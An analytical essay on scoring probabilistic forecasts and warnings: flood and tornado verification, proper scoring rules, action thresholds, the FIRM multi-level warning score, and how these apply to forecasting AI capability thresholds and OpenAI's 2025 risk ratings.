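Early percentiles can also help forecasters correct their errors, provided the event is common enough. For Botany Bay in Sydney, Taggart and colleagues used a weather model to forecast when the wind would first pass 15 knots, the limit for small boats, during an 18-hour period each day. They learned the model's typical errors from 2023 and used them to turn its single-time forecasts for 2024 into intervals. The average penalty fell from 6.02 to 2.66 hours. The wind passed 15 knots on 73% of days in 2023, so they had plenty of events to learn from. They warn that rarer events would need more data.

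### Two forecasting systems on the Hawkesbury

The flood trial compared two systems the Bureau uses for the Hawkesbury and the Nepean, two stretches of the same river. Both systems run each of their rainfall forecasts through the same river model to get a forecast of the river's height. System A has 12 rainfall forecasts, each from a different weather model. System B has 32, which come from a random rainfall generator for the first part of the week and from weather models after that. If 8 of the 32 river forecasts pass a flood level within two days, B's probability of a flood by then is 25%.

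The systems issued forecasts for eight locations at 665 times between 9 May 2024 and 31 July 2025, every three hours when there was a flood risk and once a day otherwise. Most outcomes were right-censored, because in more than 81% of cases the river did not pass even the minor flood level within the seven days. The table gives the average twCRPS in hours, with the cut-off at the end of the seven days. The p-value is roughly the chance of a lead at least as large as A's if the two systems were equally good.

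| | Minor floods | Moderate floods | Major floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3.291 | 0.624 | 0.001 |
| System B | 3.736 | 0.820 | 0.009 |
| p-value | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.008 |

System A did better at all three levels. Its penalty was 12% lower for minor floods and 24% lower for moderate ones. The evidence for minor floods is not very strong, because when Taggart and colleagues instead scored the two systems' 25th-to-75th-percentile intervals, A's lead was small enough to be due to chance (3.771 hours against 4.014, p = 0.171).

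There were also far fewer floods than forecasts. The trial lasted 449 days, so if the systems issued at least one forecast every day, about 31 days of three-hourly forecasts would be enough to bring the total to 665 issue times, and those days would supply more than a third of them. One flood can fall within the seven-day range of 56 successive three-hourly forecasts, which share much of the same weather. Taggart and colleagues averaged the scores over the eight locations and used a test that allows for similarity between successive forecasts. That is the right approach, but the result still depends on a small number of floods.

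### How many of the floods were major?

The trial's strongest p-value is for major floods, and there were probably none.

The river flooded badly in June 2024, a month into the trial. Hawkesbury City Council's *Disaster and Emergency Committee* (2024) records a peak of 10.144 metres at North Richmond, where the river closed the bridge for two days. The major flood level there is 10.50 metres, according to a warning quoted in Hills to Hawkesbury's *Flood Summary For The Hawkesbury, Colo & Macdonald Rivers*. A flood in April, before the trial began, had peaked 0.37 metres higher, about a centimetre above the major level. Further upstream at Menangle Bridge, Weatherzone's *Another Sydney region deluge as Warragamba Dam spills* (2024) described the June flooding as moderate.

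These reports don't cover all eight locations for the whole trial, but the scores almost rule out a major flood. An average of 0.001 hours over 5,320 forecasts (665 times eight) totals about 5 hours. If a major flood had occurred at any location, a single forecast that gave it no chance five days ahead would have added 48 hours. System A could have kept its total that low only by forecasting the flood almost perfectly all week.

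If there were no major floods, the last column of the table compares only false alarms. System B gave higher probabilities than A to major floods that didn't happen. Perhaps B exaggerates the danger, or perhaps A underestimates it and was lucky that the trial missed the April flood. A system that could not forecast a major flood would have scored zero and beaten both, for the same reason that forecasters who give low probabilities lead until an event occurs.

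The p-value of 0.008 doesn't help to decide between these explanations. In this kind of test, B could produce it by giving similar false alarms at about six independent issue times when A gave none. A's score also doesn't show that A never warned of a major flood, because Taggart and colleagues corrected for the number of forecasts in each system. Under that correction, A receives no penalty if just one of its 12 river forecasts shows a major flood and the flood doesn't come.

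The result for moderate floods is more informative, because the river did pass the moderate level at North Richmond in June 2024, so the systems were tested on when that would happen. Organisers of AI forecasts could also score several thresholds at once and publish the number of crossings next to each score. Readers could then see when a ranking for the most dangerous level was based on no crossings.

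### Scoring two forecasts of an AI threshold

In an invented example, two forecasters estimate the probability that an AI system will have crossed a stated capability threshold by the end of each of the next six years.

| By the end of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 10% | 25% | 45% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Late forecaster | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 28% | 40% |

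Three years have now passed and no system has crossed the threshold. With yearly forecasts, the twCRPS is just the sum of the yearly Brier scores so far. The early forecaster's penalty is

0.10² + 0.25² + 0.45² = 0.275

and the late forecaster's is 0.013. The late forecaster is well ahead, but this is weak evidence that he is right. Even if the early forecaster's probabilities were exactly correct, there was a 55% chance of no crossing in the first three years, and he would lead in every such case. Her expected penalty after three years would still be lower than his, at 0.525 against 0.694, because he would do so badly if a crossing came early.

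Now suppose a system crosses the threshold in year 4. The questions for years 1 to 3 keep their scores, and those for year 4 onwards resolve Yes. By the end of year 5, the early forecaster has added 0.35² and 0.20², and the late forecaster has added 0.82² and 0.72². The table also shows what happens if the crossing comes a year later.

| Crossing and scoring date | twCRPS, early | twCRPS, late | Logarithmic, early | Logarithmic, late |
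|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crossing, end of year 3 | 0.275 | 0.013 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Crossing in year 4, end of year 5 | 0.438 | 1.204 | 1.61 | 2.53 |
| Crossing in year 5, end of year 5 | 0.738 | 0.564 | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| Crossing in year 5, end of year 6 | 0.748 | 0.924 | 1.90 | 2.30 |

The crossing in year 4 puts the early forecaster far ahead. If the crossing comes in year 5 instead, the late forecaster still leads on twCRPS at the end of that year but loses the lead a year later, although nothing has happened in between. The lead changes because the extra year adds the question "Will the crossing happen by the end of year 6?" The answer is yes, and the late forecaster had given that a 40% probability.

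The logarithmic score doesn't change after the crossing, because it depends only on the probability each forecaster gave to the year it happened. The early forecaster gave year 5 a 15% chance (80% minus 65%) and the late forecaster gave it 10%, so the early forecaster leads as soon as the crossing happens. This stability makes the logarithmic score easier to explain to forecasters, but it gives no credit for probability placed on nearby years. A forecaster who had put nearly all her probability on year 4 would score very badly if the crossing came in January of year 5, while the twCRPS would penalize her mainly for a single year.

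### When nobody has fixed the scoring date

Organisers can publish scores every year without giving forecasters a reason to hedge, because honest probabilities minimise the expected penalty at every cut-off. But they must say in advance which cut-off will decide the prize. Otherwise, they could choose the winner by choosing when to stop. If the crossing came in year 5, the late forecaster would win if the contest ended that December, and the early forecaster would win if it ran for another year.

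A tempting rule is to end the contest in the year when the crossing happens, since the question is then over. That rule makes the twCRPS improper. The organisers would score the year-4 question only if no system had crossed the threshold in the first three years. The early forecaster's best report for year 4 would then be her probability of a crossing in that year given that none had happened before:

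(65% − 45%)/(100% − 45%) = 36%

She believes the probability is 65% but should report 36%. The late forecaster's best report falls from 18% to 9%. The organisers can avoid this by naming a final year at the start. If the final year is year 6 and the crossing comes in year 4, they can calculate the final scores immediately, because the questions for years 5 and 6 are certain to resolve Yes.

Sometimes the end date is unpredictable, for instance because a forecasting project may lose its funding. If the date has nothing to do with the event and the organisers know it for every question, they can use it as the cut-off and honest reporting is still optimal. Scoring is harder if they stop watching a question once the event happens, because they never learn when they would otherwise have stopped. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* handles this by averaging over the possible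 end dates. Its version of the CRPS weights each date after the event by the chance that the project would still have been running. If that chance was 80% for the year after a crossing, the Brier score for that year gets 0.8 of its usual weight.

The organisers have to estimate that chance separately from the forecasts. In simulations for the same paper, several older scores that recalculated their adjustments from each forecast did not rank the true forecast first, and three of them ranked it last of five in one setting. The paper's own scores ranked it first every time.

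No adjustment makes it possible to score a forecast beyond the observed period. Two years of records can't test a probability for year 5, even if many of the questions resolved within those two years.

The most serious problem arises when the end of the records is related to the event being forecast. The paper includes forecasts of kidney injury in intensive care, where the records stop when a patient dies or leaves the unit. Very ill patients may be more likely both to die and to develop kidney injury, and if the available measurements don't capture how ill they are, the worse forecast can get the better score. It is generally impossible to tell from the records alone how large that distortion is.

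Something similar could happen with AI if a developer publishes its dangerous-capability test results every quarter but stops when its models get close to the threshold. Forecasters who said "not soon" would have excellent scores up to the last published test, and the crossing that would have ruined those scores might never be recorded. Organisers should therefore decide in advance who will test the models if the developer stops publishing.

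## Tornado and flood warnings: scoring the decision to warn

A warning combines a forecast's probability of an event with a judgement about how bad it would be to miss the event or raise a false alarm. Two people can agree that a tornado has a 5% chance and still disagree about whether to warn. An evaluator therefore can't call a warning good or bad without knowing how the warning service weighed misses against false alarms.

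### The action threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 20, in whatever units the users choose. If the event has probability p, a warning has an expected cost of 1 − p, because that is the chance of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of 20p. Warning is cheaper when

20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21

The action threshold is therefore about 4.8%. In general, if a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(R + 1). It is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, 25% when a miss is three times as bad, and 1% when a miss is 99 times as bad.

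Meteorologists usually describe this decision with the cost–loss model. A user can pay C for protection or risk losing L, and she should pay when p is above C/L. A false alarm costs her C. A miss costs her L − C rather than L, because she would have paid C even with a perfect forecast. If protection costs 1 and the loss is 21, the threshold is again 1/21.

The threshold depends on whose losses count. An AI company that delays a model loses revenue, while other people would bear most of the harm from a missed danger. Left to itself, the company would probably choose a higher threshold than the public would want.

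Multiplying the penalty on a probability forecast by 20 when the event happens gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate the probability. A penalty of 20 for a missed warning does not, because it applies to her decision whether to warn. The penalties for missed warnings and false alarms determine the probability at which she should start warning, so she can report an honest 6% and still issue a warning.

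The older yes/no scores imply thresholds for warning that don't depend on the user's costs. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, point out that the threat score's threshold also changes with the forecaster's record. With h hits, m misses and f false alarms so far, a forecaster improves her expected threat score by warning whenever the probability is above h/(2h + m + f). For Finley's tornado forecasts that would be 28/151, or about 19%. A less skilful forecaster would have a lower threshold, so she would have to warn more readily to maximise her expected score, even though the public's costs don't depend on who makes the forecast.

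### Building proper scores out of decisions

Schervish's theorem, which explained why the Brier and logarithmic scores treat small probabilities so differently, follows from the action threshold. We can imagine one user for every threshold c between 0 and 1, each of whom acts if the reported probability q is above her threshold. Her loss is c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss, and the ratio of these losses makes c the right threshold for her.

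If the event doesn't happen, every user with a threshold below q has acted for nothing. With equal weight on all thresholds, their losses add up to

∫ c dc, taken from 0 to q, = q²/2

If the event does happen, the users with thresholds above q have failed to act, and they lose

∫ (1 − c) dc, taken from q to 1, = (1 − q)²/2

Together these make half the Brier score. If each threshold has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the weight cancels the c in the first integral and the 1 − c in the second. The integrals are then −ln(1 − q) and −ln q, the two cases of the logarithmic score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) has the same derivation with every loss doubled, so equal weights give the whole Brier score.

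Honest reporting is optimal whatever the weights. A user with threshold c does best to act exactly when the probability is above c, so a forecaster who reports her belief leads every user to the decision she thinks best for them. Schervish's theorem is the converse, that every proper yes/no score is such a mixture. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains that the theorem's conditions exclude scores that are infinite whatever the forecaster says and scores that jump to infinity at 0 or 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* adds that the score is strictly proper if the weight is positive at almost every threshold.

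*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine forecasts, checks the logarithmic case numerically. In one simulated setting, a simple average scored 0.0891 bits per round worse than an ideal forecast under the logarithmic score. Adding up the extra decision costs with weights of 1/(c(1 − c)) gave the same figure.

A body that acts when the forecast probability reaches 1% can therefore choose weights that emphasize low probabilities without giving forecasters a reason to hedge. One simple option is a weight of 1/c.

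| Weight on threshold c | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Weight at 1% compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (half the Brier score) | (1 − q)²/2 | q²/2 | 1 |
| 1/(c(1 − c)) (logarithmic) | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) | 25 |
| 1/c | q − 1 − ln q | q | 50 |

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a family of such weights to score AI agents' own estimates of whether they will complete a task. The weight at threshold c has the form c^(a−1)(1 − c)^(b−1), and lowering a relative to b moves weight towards low thresholds.

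The organisers could also ignore every threshold outside a band by moving any forecast outside it to the nearest edge and then applying an ordinary proper score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that the result is proper but not strictly proper. With a band from 0.5% to 2% and the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0.2% counts as 0.5% and a forecast of 3% counts as 2%. The higher forecast scores 1.386 more than the lower one if the event happens and 0.015 less if it doesn't. It therefore scores better in the long run if events occur on more than about 1.1% of questions, which is close to the threshold for a body that acts at 1%. However, forecasts of 3% and 90% get identical scores, which would matter a great deal if the body later had to decide whether to take more drastic action.

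Evaluators who don't choose the weights may end up with bad ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes how the statistician David Hand independently arrived at the mixture idea and applied it to the AUC, a common machine-learning measure of how well a classifier ranks cases. For a calibrated classifier, the AUC is also a mixture of decision losses, but with undesirable weights.

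### The American tornado record

The US National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to a presentation by its director, Graham (2026). The Service has annual goals for three measures of these warnings. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) checked its results for the Commerce Department's inspector general in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. The last column covers fiscal years 2011 to 2022.

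| Measure | How the Service calculates it | Current goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Average share of a tornado's time on the ground that was under a warning | At least 72% | Consistently missed |
| False alarm ratio | Share of warnings with no tornado | At most 71% | Met in 9 years |
| Lead time | Average notice for each minute of a tornado, counting zero if there was no warning | At least 13 minutes | Consistently missed |

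Annual detection rates in NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, published by the Service's parent agency, include several between 57% and 64%.

A false alarm ratio of 71%, which means that a tornado follows 29% of warnings, can be sensible if misses do enough harm. Forecasters presumably issue some warnings at probabilities below the average, so if they are well calibrated, their threshold for warning is below 29%. They are then treating a miss as more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. Taggart and colleagues show that a more exact figure derived from the numbers of misses and false alarms can be badly wrong. In their simulations of rare events, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who warns above 50%, and so treats both errors as equally bad, produces more misses than false alarms.

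The Service's attitude to false alarms has changed. In fiscal 2005 it detected 75% of tornadoes with a false alarm ratio of 77% and an average lead time of 13 minutes, according to the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget*. It missed its false alarm goal that year, and NOAA explained that emergency managers and the media had said in surveys that more false alarms were "tolerable" in return for longer lead times and better detection. The 2005 figures aren't comparable with later ones because warnings covered whole counties until October 2007, when the Service moved to smaller, storm-shaped areas.

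Forecasters appear to have raised their threshold for issuing warnings after the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, studied warnings from 1986 to 2016 and found the largest changes in 2012, when the detection rate, the false alarm ratio and the lead time all fell. The National Weather Service had also shortened the default duration of a warning.

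Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory, which treats a system's skill at telling events from non-events and its readiness to issue a warning as separate quantities. Detections and false alarms fell together, which fits a higher threshold for warning better than a loss of skill. A loss of skill would have meant fewer detections at the same false alarm ratio, or more false alarms at the same detection rate. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause but also report a higher threshold as the explanation.

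Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a new policy turns 10 hits into misses and removes 100 false alarms, it is worth having only if a miss is less than 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Separate goals for detection and false alarms don't specify that ratio, and they can lead to strange decisions near the end of the year.

Suppose a service has detected 80 of 100 tornadoes and issued 200 false alarms. Its detection rate is comfortably above its goal, but its false alarm ratio is 71.4%, just over the limit. Two more hits with no more false alarms would lower the ratio to 70.9%. If ten more tornadoes are on the way, the service can meet both goals by warning only of the two it is sure of and missing the other eight. Taggart and colleagues found the same incentive in the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's annual targets for fire weather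 warnings, which require a detection rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40%. In their idealised model, it is reasonable to start the year by warning when the probability of a fire weather event is above about 30%, but a forecaster with too many false alarms late in the year should warn only when an event is almost certain.

A tornado can have a positive official lead time even when the warning came after it touched down. In December 2022 a tornado near Dallas stayed on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. People in its path at the start had no warning. Its official lead time is nevertheless 2.65 minutes, because the measure averages over every minute the tornado was on the ground, including those after the warning. Bewley and colleagues found that NOAA was publishing these averages with an older definition attached, under which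 the lead time would have been zero. Since 2017 the difference between the two methods has added 0.85 minutes, or 12%, to the national figure, which implies about 8 minutes instead of about 7.

Average lead time also depends on things forecasters don't control. If a warning is in place before a tornado forms, each extra minute the tornado spends on the ground adds 30 seconds to its average lead time. Since tornadoes without a warning count as zero, a lower detection rate reduces the overall average even if every warning comes as early as before. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General had already objected in 2003 that the average did not give the full picture.

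The Service does better on the most serious tornadoes. Since 2008 it has met its lead-time goal for tornadoes rated EF3 or higher on the damage scale, which runs from EF0 to EF5. There are about 44 of these a year among some 1,400 tornadoes, so they hardly affect the overall average, which understates how well the Service warns of the tornadoes that matter most. For AI alerts, an overall average could easily err in the other direction, because many correct alerts about minor abilities could hide a failure on a dangerous one.

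### Do false alarms weaken the response?

The main argument for a high threshold is that people stop responding after too many false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested this using differences in the false alarm ratio across the United States from 1986 onwards. After controlling for other influences on casualties, Simmons and Sutter found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the local ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect was similar when they measured false alarms over areas of different sizes and periods of different lengths.

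They also found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties by about the same amount, and concluded that the Weather Service couldn't save lives by trading more false alarms for more detections, or the reverse. We would expect roughly this result if the threshold was already about right, because small changes near the best threshold make little difference.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. Neither the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person would take protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their impressions of the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. People who thought false alarms were more common were actually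 more likely to take shelter. Other survey research also found that a county's actual ratio doesn't predict what residents believe it to be, but found that it does predict how they respond to warnings.

These findings are hard to reconcile, partly because the studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, the outcomes that ultimately matter, but regions with many false alarms may differ in other ways that also make tornadoes deadlier. A survey gets closer to individual behaviour but relies on self-reports. If residents don't know their local false alarm ratio, it is unclear how the ratio could change their behaviour, except through recent experience or through local officials and broadcasters.

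False alarms probably reduce trust somewhat, but not enough to justify avoiding them above all else. Taggart and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which false alarms reduced trust only moderately, while adding a well-explained probability to the forecast had a larger positive effect.

The harm from a false alarm should include the loss of trust. Suppose a false alarm causes 1 unit of harm through disruption and another 1 by weakening later responses, while a miss still causes 20. The probability at which a warning is justified then rises from 1/21, or about 5%, to 2/22, or about 9%. An organiser who is unsure how large the loss of trust is can still calculate how much it would change this threshold. AI alerts would mostly go to companies and officials, who may be less forgetful than the public but may also have stronger commercial reasons to dismiss an alert after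 a few false ones.

### The Ahr valley flood of July 2021

In July 2021 floods killed more than 180 people in Germany and about 40 in Belgium. The European Flood Awareness System, which gives national authorities early notice of river floods, sent its first notices for the Rhine basin on 10 July. By 14 July it had sent more than 25 notices for parts of the Rhine and Meuse basins. The German weather service had also warned of extreme rainfall.

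Most of the German deaths occurred along the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine. The European notices went to authorities, not residents, and gave little detail about a valley that small. Local forecasters had to turn a general warning into a forecast for particular towns.

On the afternoon of 14 July, the state environment agency forecast that the river at Altenahr would rise above 5 metres. The record, from 2016, was 3.71 metres. At 5:17 pm the agency issued its highest warning level. Its forecast then fell to about 4 metres before rising to almost 7. The district authority did not declare a disaster until 11:09 pm, when it told people living within 50 metres of the river to leave. By then the water had swept through villages upstream. At the time, Germany had no system for sending an alert to every mobile phone in an area.

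The forecasts were too low, since the river probably reached about 10 metres, and the temporary drop may have encouraged officials to wait. But even 4 metres would have been a record, so the forecasts justified urgent action. The longest delay, almost six hours, came between the agency's highest warning and the district's order to leave.

A yes/no score would count the agency's warning as a hit, but anyone judging by the death toll would say the whole system failed. To find where it failed, an evaluator has to score each step separately: the probability forecast, the decision to warn, when people received the warning, and what they did next.

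The flood also destroyed the gauge at Altenahr that evening, so hydrologists had to estimate the peak afterwards from high-water marks and models, but it was clear that a flood had occurred.

### A score for warnings with several levels

Many warning services have several levels, such as a gale warning and a storm warning. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths designed a score for these services called FIRM, short for "fixed risk multicategory". Before anyone forecasts, the designers of the service set the thresholds that separate the levels, a weight for each threshold, and a number α between 0 and 1. The penalty for a miss is α/(1 − α) times the penalty for a false alarm.

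FIRM then treats each threshold as a separate yes/no warning. A miss at threshold i adds a penalty of αwᵢ and a false alarm adds (1 − α)wᵢ, where wᵢ is the threshold's weight. The total penalty is the sum over the thresholds, so being two levels out is penalized more than being one level out. A forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by issuing the highest level for which the probability of reaching that level or higher is above 1 − α.

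Suppose, as an invented example, that an independent tester will measure the cyberattack skills of a developer's next model. A mark above 40 calls for a "notice", above 60 an "alert" and above 80 an "emergency". These thresholds have weights of 1, 2 and 5. At every level, the penalty for a miss is 20 times the penalty for a false alarm, so α is 20/21 and the action threshold is 4.8%. The table multiplies the penalties by 21 to get whole numbers.

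| Issued | Mark of 40 or less | 41 to 60 | 61 to 80 | Above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 60 | 160 |
| Notice | 1 | 0 | 40 | 140 |
| Alert | 3 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Emergency | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

A forecaster gives the model a 30% chance of passing 40, an 8% chance of passing 60 and a 2% chance of passing 80. The highest level with a probability above 4.8% is the alert. Her chances of the four outcomes in the table are 70%, 22%, 6% and 2%, so the alert has an expected penalty of

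0.70 × 3 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 4.54

The expected penalty is 11.2 for issuing nothing, 5.9 for a notice and 7.44 for an emergency. She should therefore issue the notice, even though there is a 92% chance that the model won't reach that level.

Like other weights fixed in advance, these don't affect her choice. If the organisers raised the weight on the top threshold from 5 to 50, declaring an emergency at 2% would still be the wrong decision. To change that, they would have to change the cost ratio.

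Taggart and colleagues advise public services against changing the ratio only for the top level, because this can produce absurd instructions. In their example, forecasters should issue the lower warning only if the chance of passing its threshold is above 90%, and the higher warning if the chance of passing its threshold is above 10%. When those chances are 84% and 16%, no warning and the higher warning are both better choices than the lower warning. For AI, a miss probably does become worse relative to a false alarm as the level of danger rises. The organisers could handle that by running the emergency notice as a separate service, which Taggart and colleagues also suggest for cases where different ratios are necessary.

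A sharp threshold can also seem unfair when the forecaster expected 59 and the model scores 61. FIRM has an optional discount for results close to a threshold, but it makes the rule for choosing a level harder to explain, because the choice then depends on how far the mark might go past the threshold as well as on the probability that it will. Organisers could instead ask forecasters for a full probability distribution over marks. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows that the CRPS adds up decision losses over every mark and every action threshold, and that organisers can weight both.

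Taggart and colleagues tested FIRM on two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. The warning levels were 50 mm and 100 mm, with weights of 1 and 4, and the penalty for a miss was three times that for a false alarm. They compared an automated system with the official forecasts, which meteorologists had adjusted by hand.

| | Automated | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level warnings issued | 48 | 219 |
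| Days above 100 mm with a top-level warning (out of 114) | 27 | 65 |
| Share of total penalty from misses | 87% | 49% |
| Total penalty | 555 | 567 |

The meteorologists caught more than twice as many of the worst days but raised many more false alarms, and with these penalties the two systems scored almost equally. If a miss had been penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the meteorologists' official forecasts would have looked far better on the same warnings. The study covered 78,713 forecasts, but the two systems' average scores differed on only 32 of the 731 days, and the difference between the systems could easily have been due to chance.

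FIRM can also distinguish bad probabilities from a bad warning threshold. With these penalties, both systems should have warned above 25% if their probabilities were well calibrated. The official forecasts predicted heavy rain too often, so they would have scored best by warning above 34%. The automated forecasts predicted it too rarely and would have scored best by warning above 16%. Correcting for this would have improved the official forecasts' score by 7% and put them slightly ahead of the automated ones.

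The rule can also account for lead time. Early warnings give people more time, but the service may have to withdraw them. In an illustration using the same rainfall data, Taggart and colleagues penalized withdrawing an early warning 15 times as heavily as failing to issue it early. The best threshold for warning two days ahead was then 35% for the automated system and 40% for the official forecasts, compared with 25% one day ahead.

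### Using these methods for AI warnings

An AI early-warning system could use most of these methods. Its organisers would publish how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm before anyone issues an alert. Companies that switch on safeguards before they know whether a model is dangerous enough to need them are already applying an action threshold. If they stated it, outsiders could debate how they weigh misses against false alarms. People will disagree about whether a miss is 20 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but it is much better to have that argument beforehand than after an expensive false alarm or a disaster, when every miss looks unforgivable.

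They would also have to record every model they assessed, including the harmless ones that caused no alert, or they couldn't check the forecasters' probabilities. The official tornado measures are a poor guide here, because a service can calculate its detection rate and false alarm ratio without counting correct negatives.

Lead time should be compared with the time that safeguards take to prepare. Suppose a company needs four months, and its last two alerts came twelve months before one crossing and on the day of another. The average lead time of six months is longer than the company needs, but it was unprepared for the second crossing. The share of crossings with at least four months' notice, here one half, is a more useful figure. The right threshold for an early alert may also differ from the Australian one. Withdrawing a flood warning damages trust, but a company that starts work on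 safeguards before it needs them loses much less, since it will probably need them for a later model. That would favour a lower threshold for modest early preparations and a higher one for stopping a release.

The forecasters and the people who issue alerts should get separate scores. If the published threshold is 4.8%, the forecasters say 3% and the model proves dangerous, the officials who issued no alert followed their instructions. The forecasters may have been wrong, the costs used to set the threshold may have been wrong, or the model may have been one of the 3 in 100 that a correct forecast would predict. A logarithmic score over many models can test whether the forecasters were wrong, but whoever set the costs has to reconsider those.

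The statistics carry over to AI much less well. The Weather Service has about 1,400 tornadoes a year to learn from, and even the 44 severe ones are more than an AI warning system can expect in a decade. If there are five threshold crossings, an alert system with a true detection rate of only 50% has a 19% chance of detecting at least four and looking excellent. Organisers could add less dangerous thresholds that models cross more often, as the Bureau does with minor floods, but skill at detecting those crossings may not extend to the most dangerous ones.

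AI systems also change in ways that storms don't. The rainfall correction from 25% to 34% is useful because next year's forecasts and weather will be much like last year's. A correction based on alerts about earlier AI models might be wrong for a model with a new design or new tools. By the time the organisers have collected enough cases, most will involve systems nobody uses any more. The harm from a miss can also change, for instance when defenders fix the weaknesses that an AI system could have attacked.

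Independent measurement of the outcome is the part of weather verification that is hardest to reproduce for AI. The Weather Service isn't fully independent, since its own offices carry out the damage surveys that decide whether a warning was right. But a tornado leaves wreckage that anyone can photograph, and after the Altenahr gauge failed, there were still high-water marks on the houses. A dangerous AI capability may leave no trace until someone uses it. If the developer runs the only tests and they fail to bring out the capability, the missed danger goes into the record as a correct decision not to warn.

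## Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels in 2025: when the threshold itself moves

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked the public to forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models by the end of 2025. Their survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* by Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025). In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system, and the organisers had to decide whether their questions could still be answered.

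OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists the old system's four categories as cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. The survey asked whether any model's "pre-mitigation" ratings, which ignore safeguards, would exceed those of o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model.

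The research organisation Epoch AI published the results together with the organisers. The two penalty columns are for the median forecast.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Ruling | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Medium or higher | Low | 60% | Yes | 0.160 | 0.51 |
| CBRN, High or higher | Medium | 30% | Yes | 0.490 | 1.20 |
| Persuasion, High or higher | Medium | 40% | None (category removed) | – | – |
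| Autonomy, Medium or higher | Low | 65% | Yes | 0.123 | 0.43 |

The crowd's mean Brier score over the three resolved questions is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Its logarithmic score is also slightly worse, at 0.715 against 0.693. The poor Brier score depends on the organisers' ruling on the disputed CBRN question. Without that question, the mean is 0.141, and if they had ruled No, the mean over all three would have been 0.124. Both are much better than 0.25.

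These figures are weak evidence about forecasting skill. If the three medians had been exactly right and the questions independent, the expected mean score would have been 0.226, with a standard deviation of 0.084. The actual score is well within that range. Epoch AI concluded that respondents had underestimated CBRN risks, but an event with a 30% chance happens 3 times in 10, so a single occurrence doesn't show that the forecast was too low.

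The respondents weren't typical of the public either. About three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. It is interesting that such a worried group still put the CBRN question at only 30%. (Specialists in a study of epidemic risk were too slow as well, expecting some biological capabilities no earlier than 2030 that AI already had, according to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*.)

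### Checking the starting levels

The organisers' pages list different starting ratings. Epoch AI's table starts CBRN at Medium and cybersecurity at Low, but Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that o1-preview had scored Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity.

Epoch AI's version is almost certainly right, and the May page seems to have swapped the cybersecurity and CBRN categories. The cybersecurity question was whether a model would reach "Medium or higher", which would have been pointless if o1-preview had already been rated Medium. The organisers resolved it Yes only when a later system, Deep Research, reached that level. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) also reports that OpenAI rated o1, the full version of o1-preview, Medium for biological and chemical threats.

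This matters to anyone who used a base rate, because reaching High takes one step from Medium but two from Low. A forecaster who thought CBRN had started at Low would have had good reason to forecast less than 30%.

### How the CBRN question came to resolve Yes

OpenAI's new framework tracked three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It had no Medium level. This did not affect the cybersecurity and autonomy questions, because Deep Research and o3-mini had already reached Medium under the old framework. If those models had come a few months later, OpenAI would have had no Medium rating to report.

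The other two questions were still open in May, when Binksmith and colleagues expected both to resolve as ambiguous because OpenAI no longer rated persuasion and had changed how it tracked CBRN. By then OpenAI had found that its newest models, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High in biology. But when discussing Deep Research, it had also said that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

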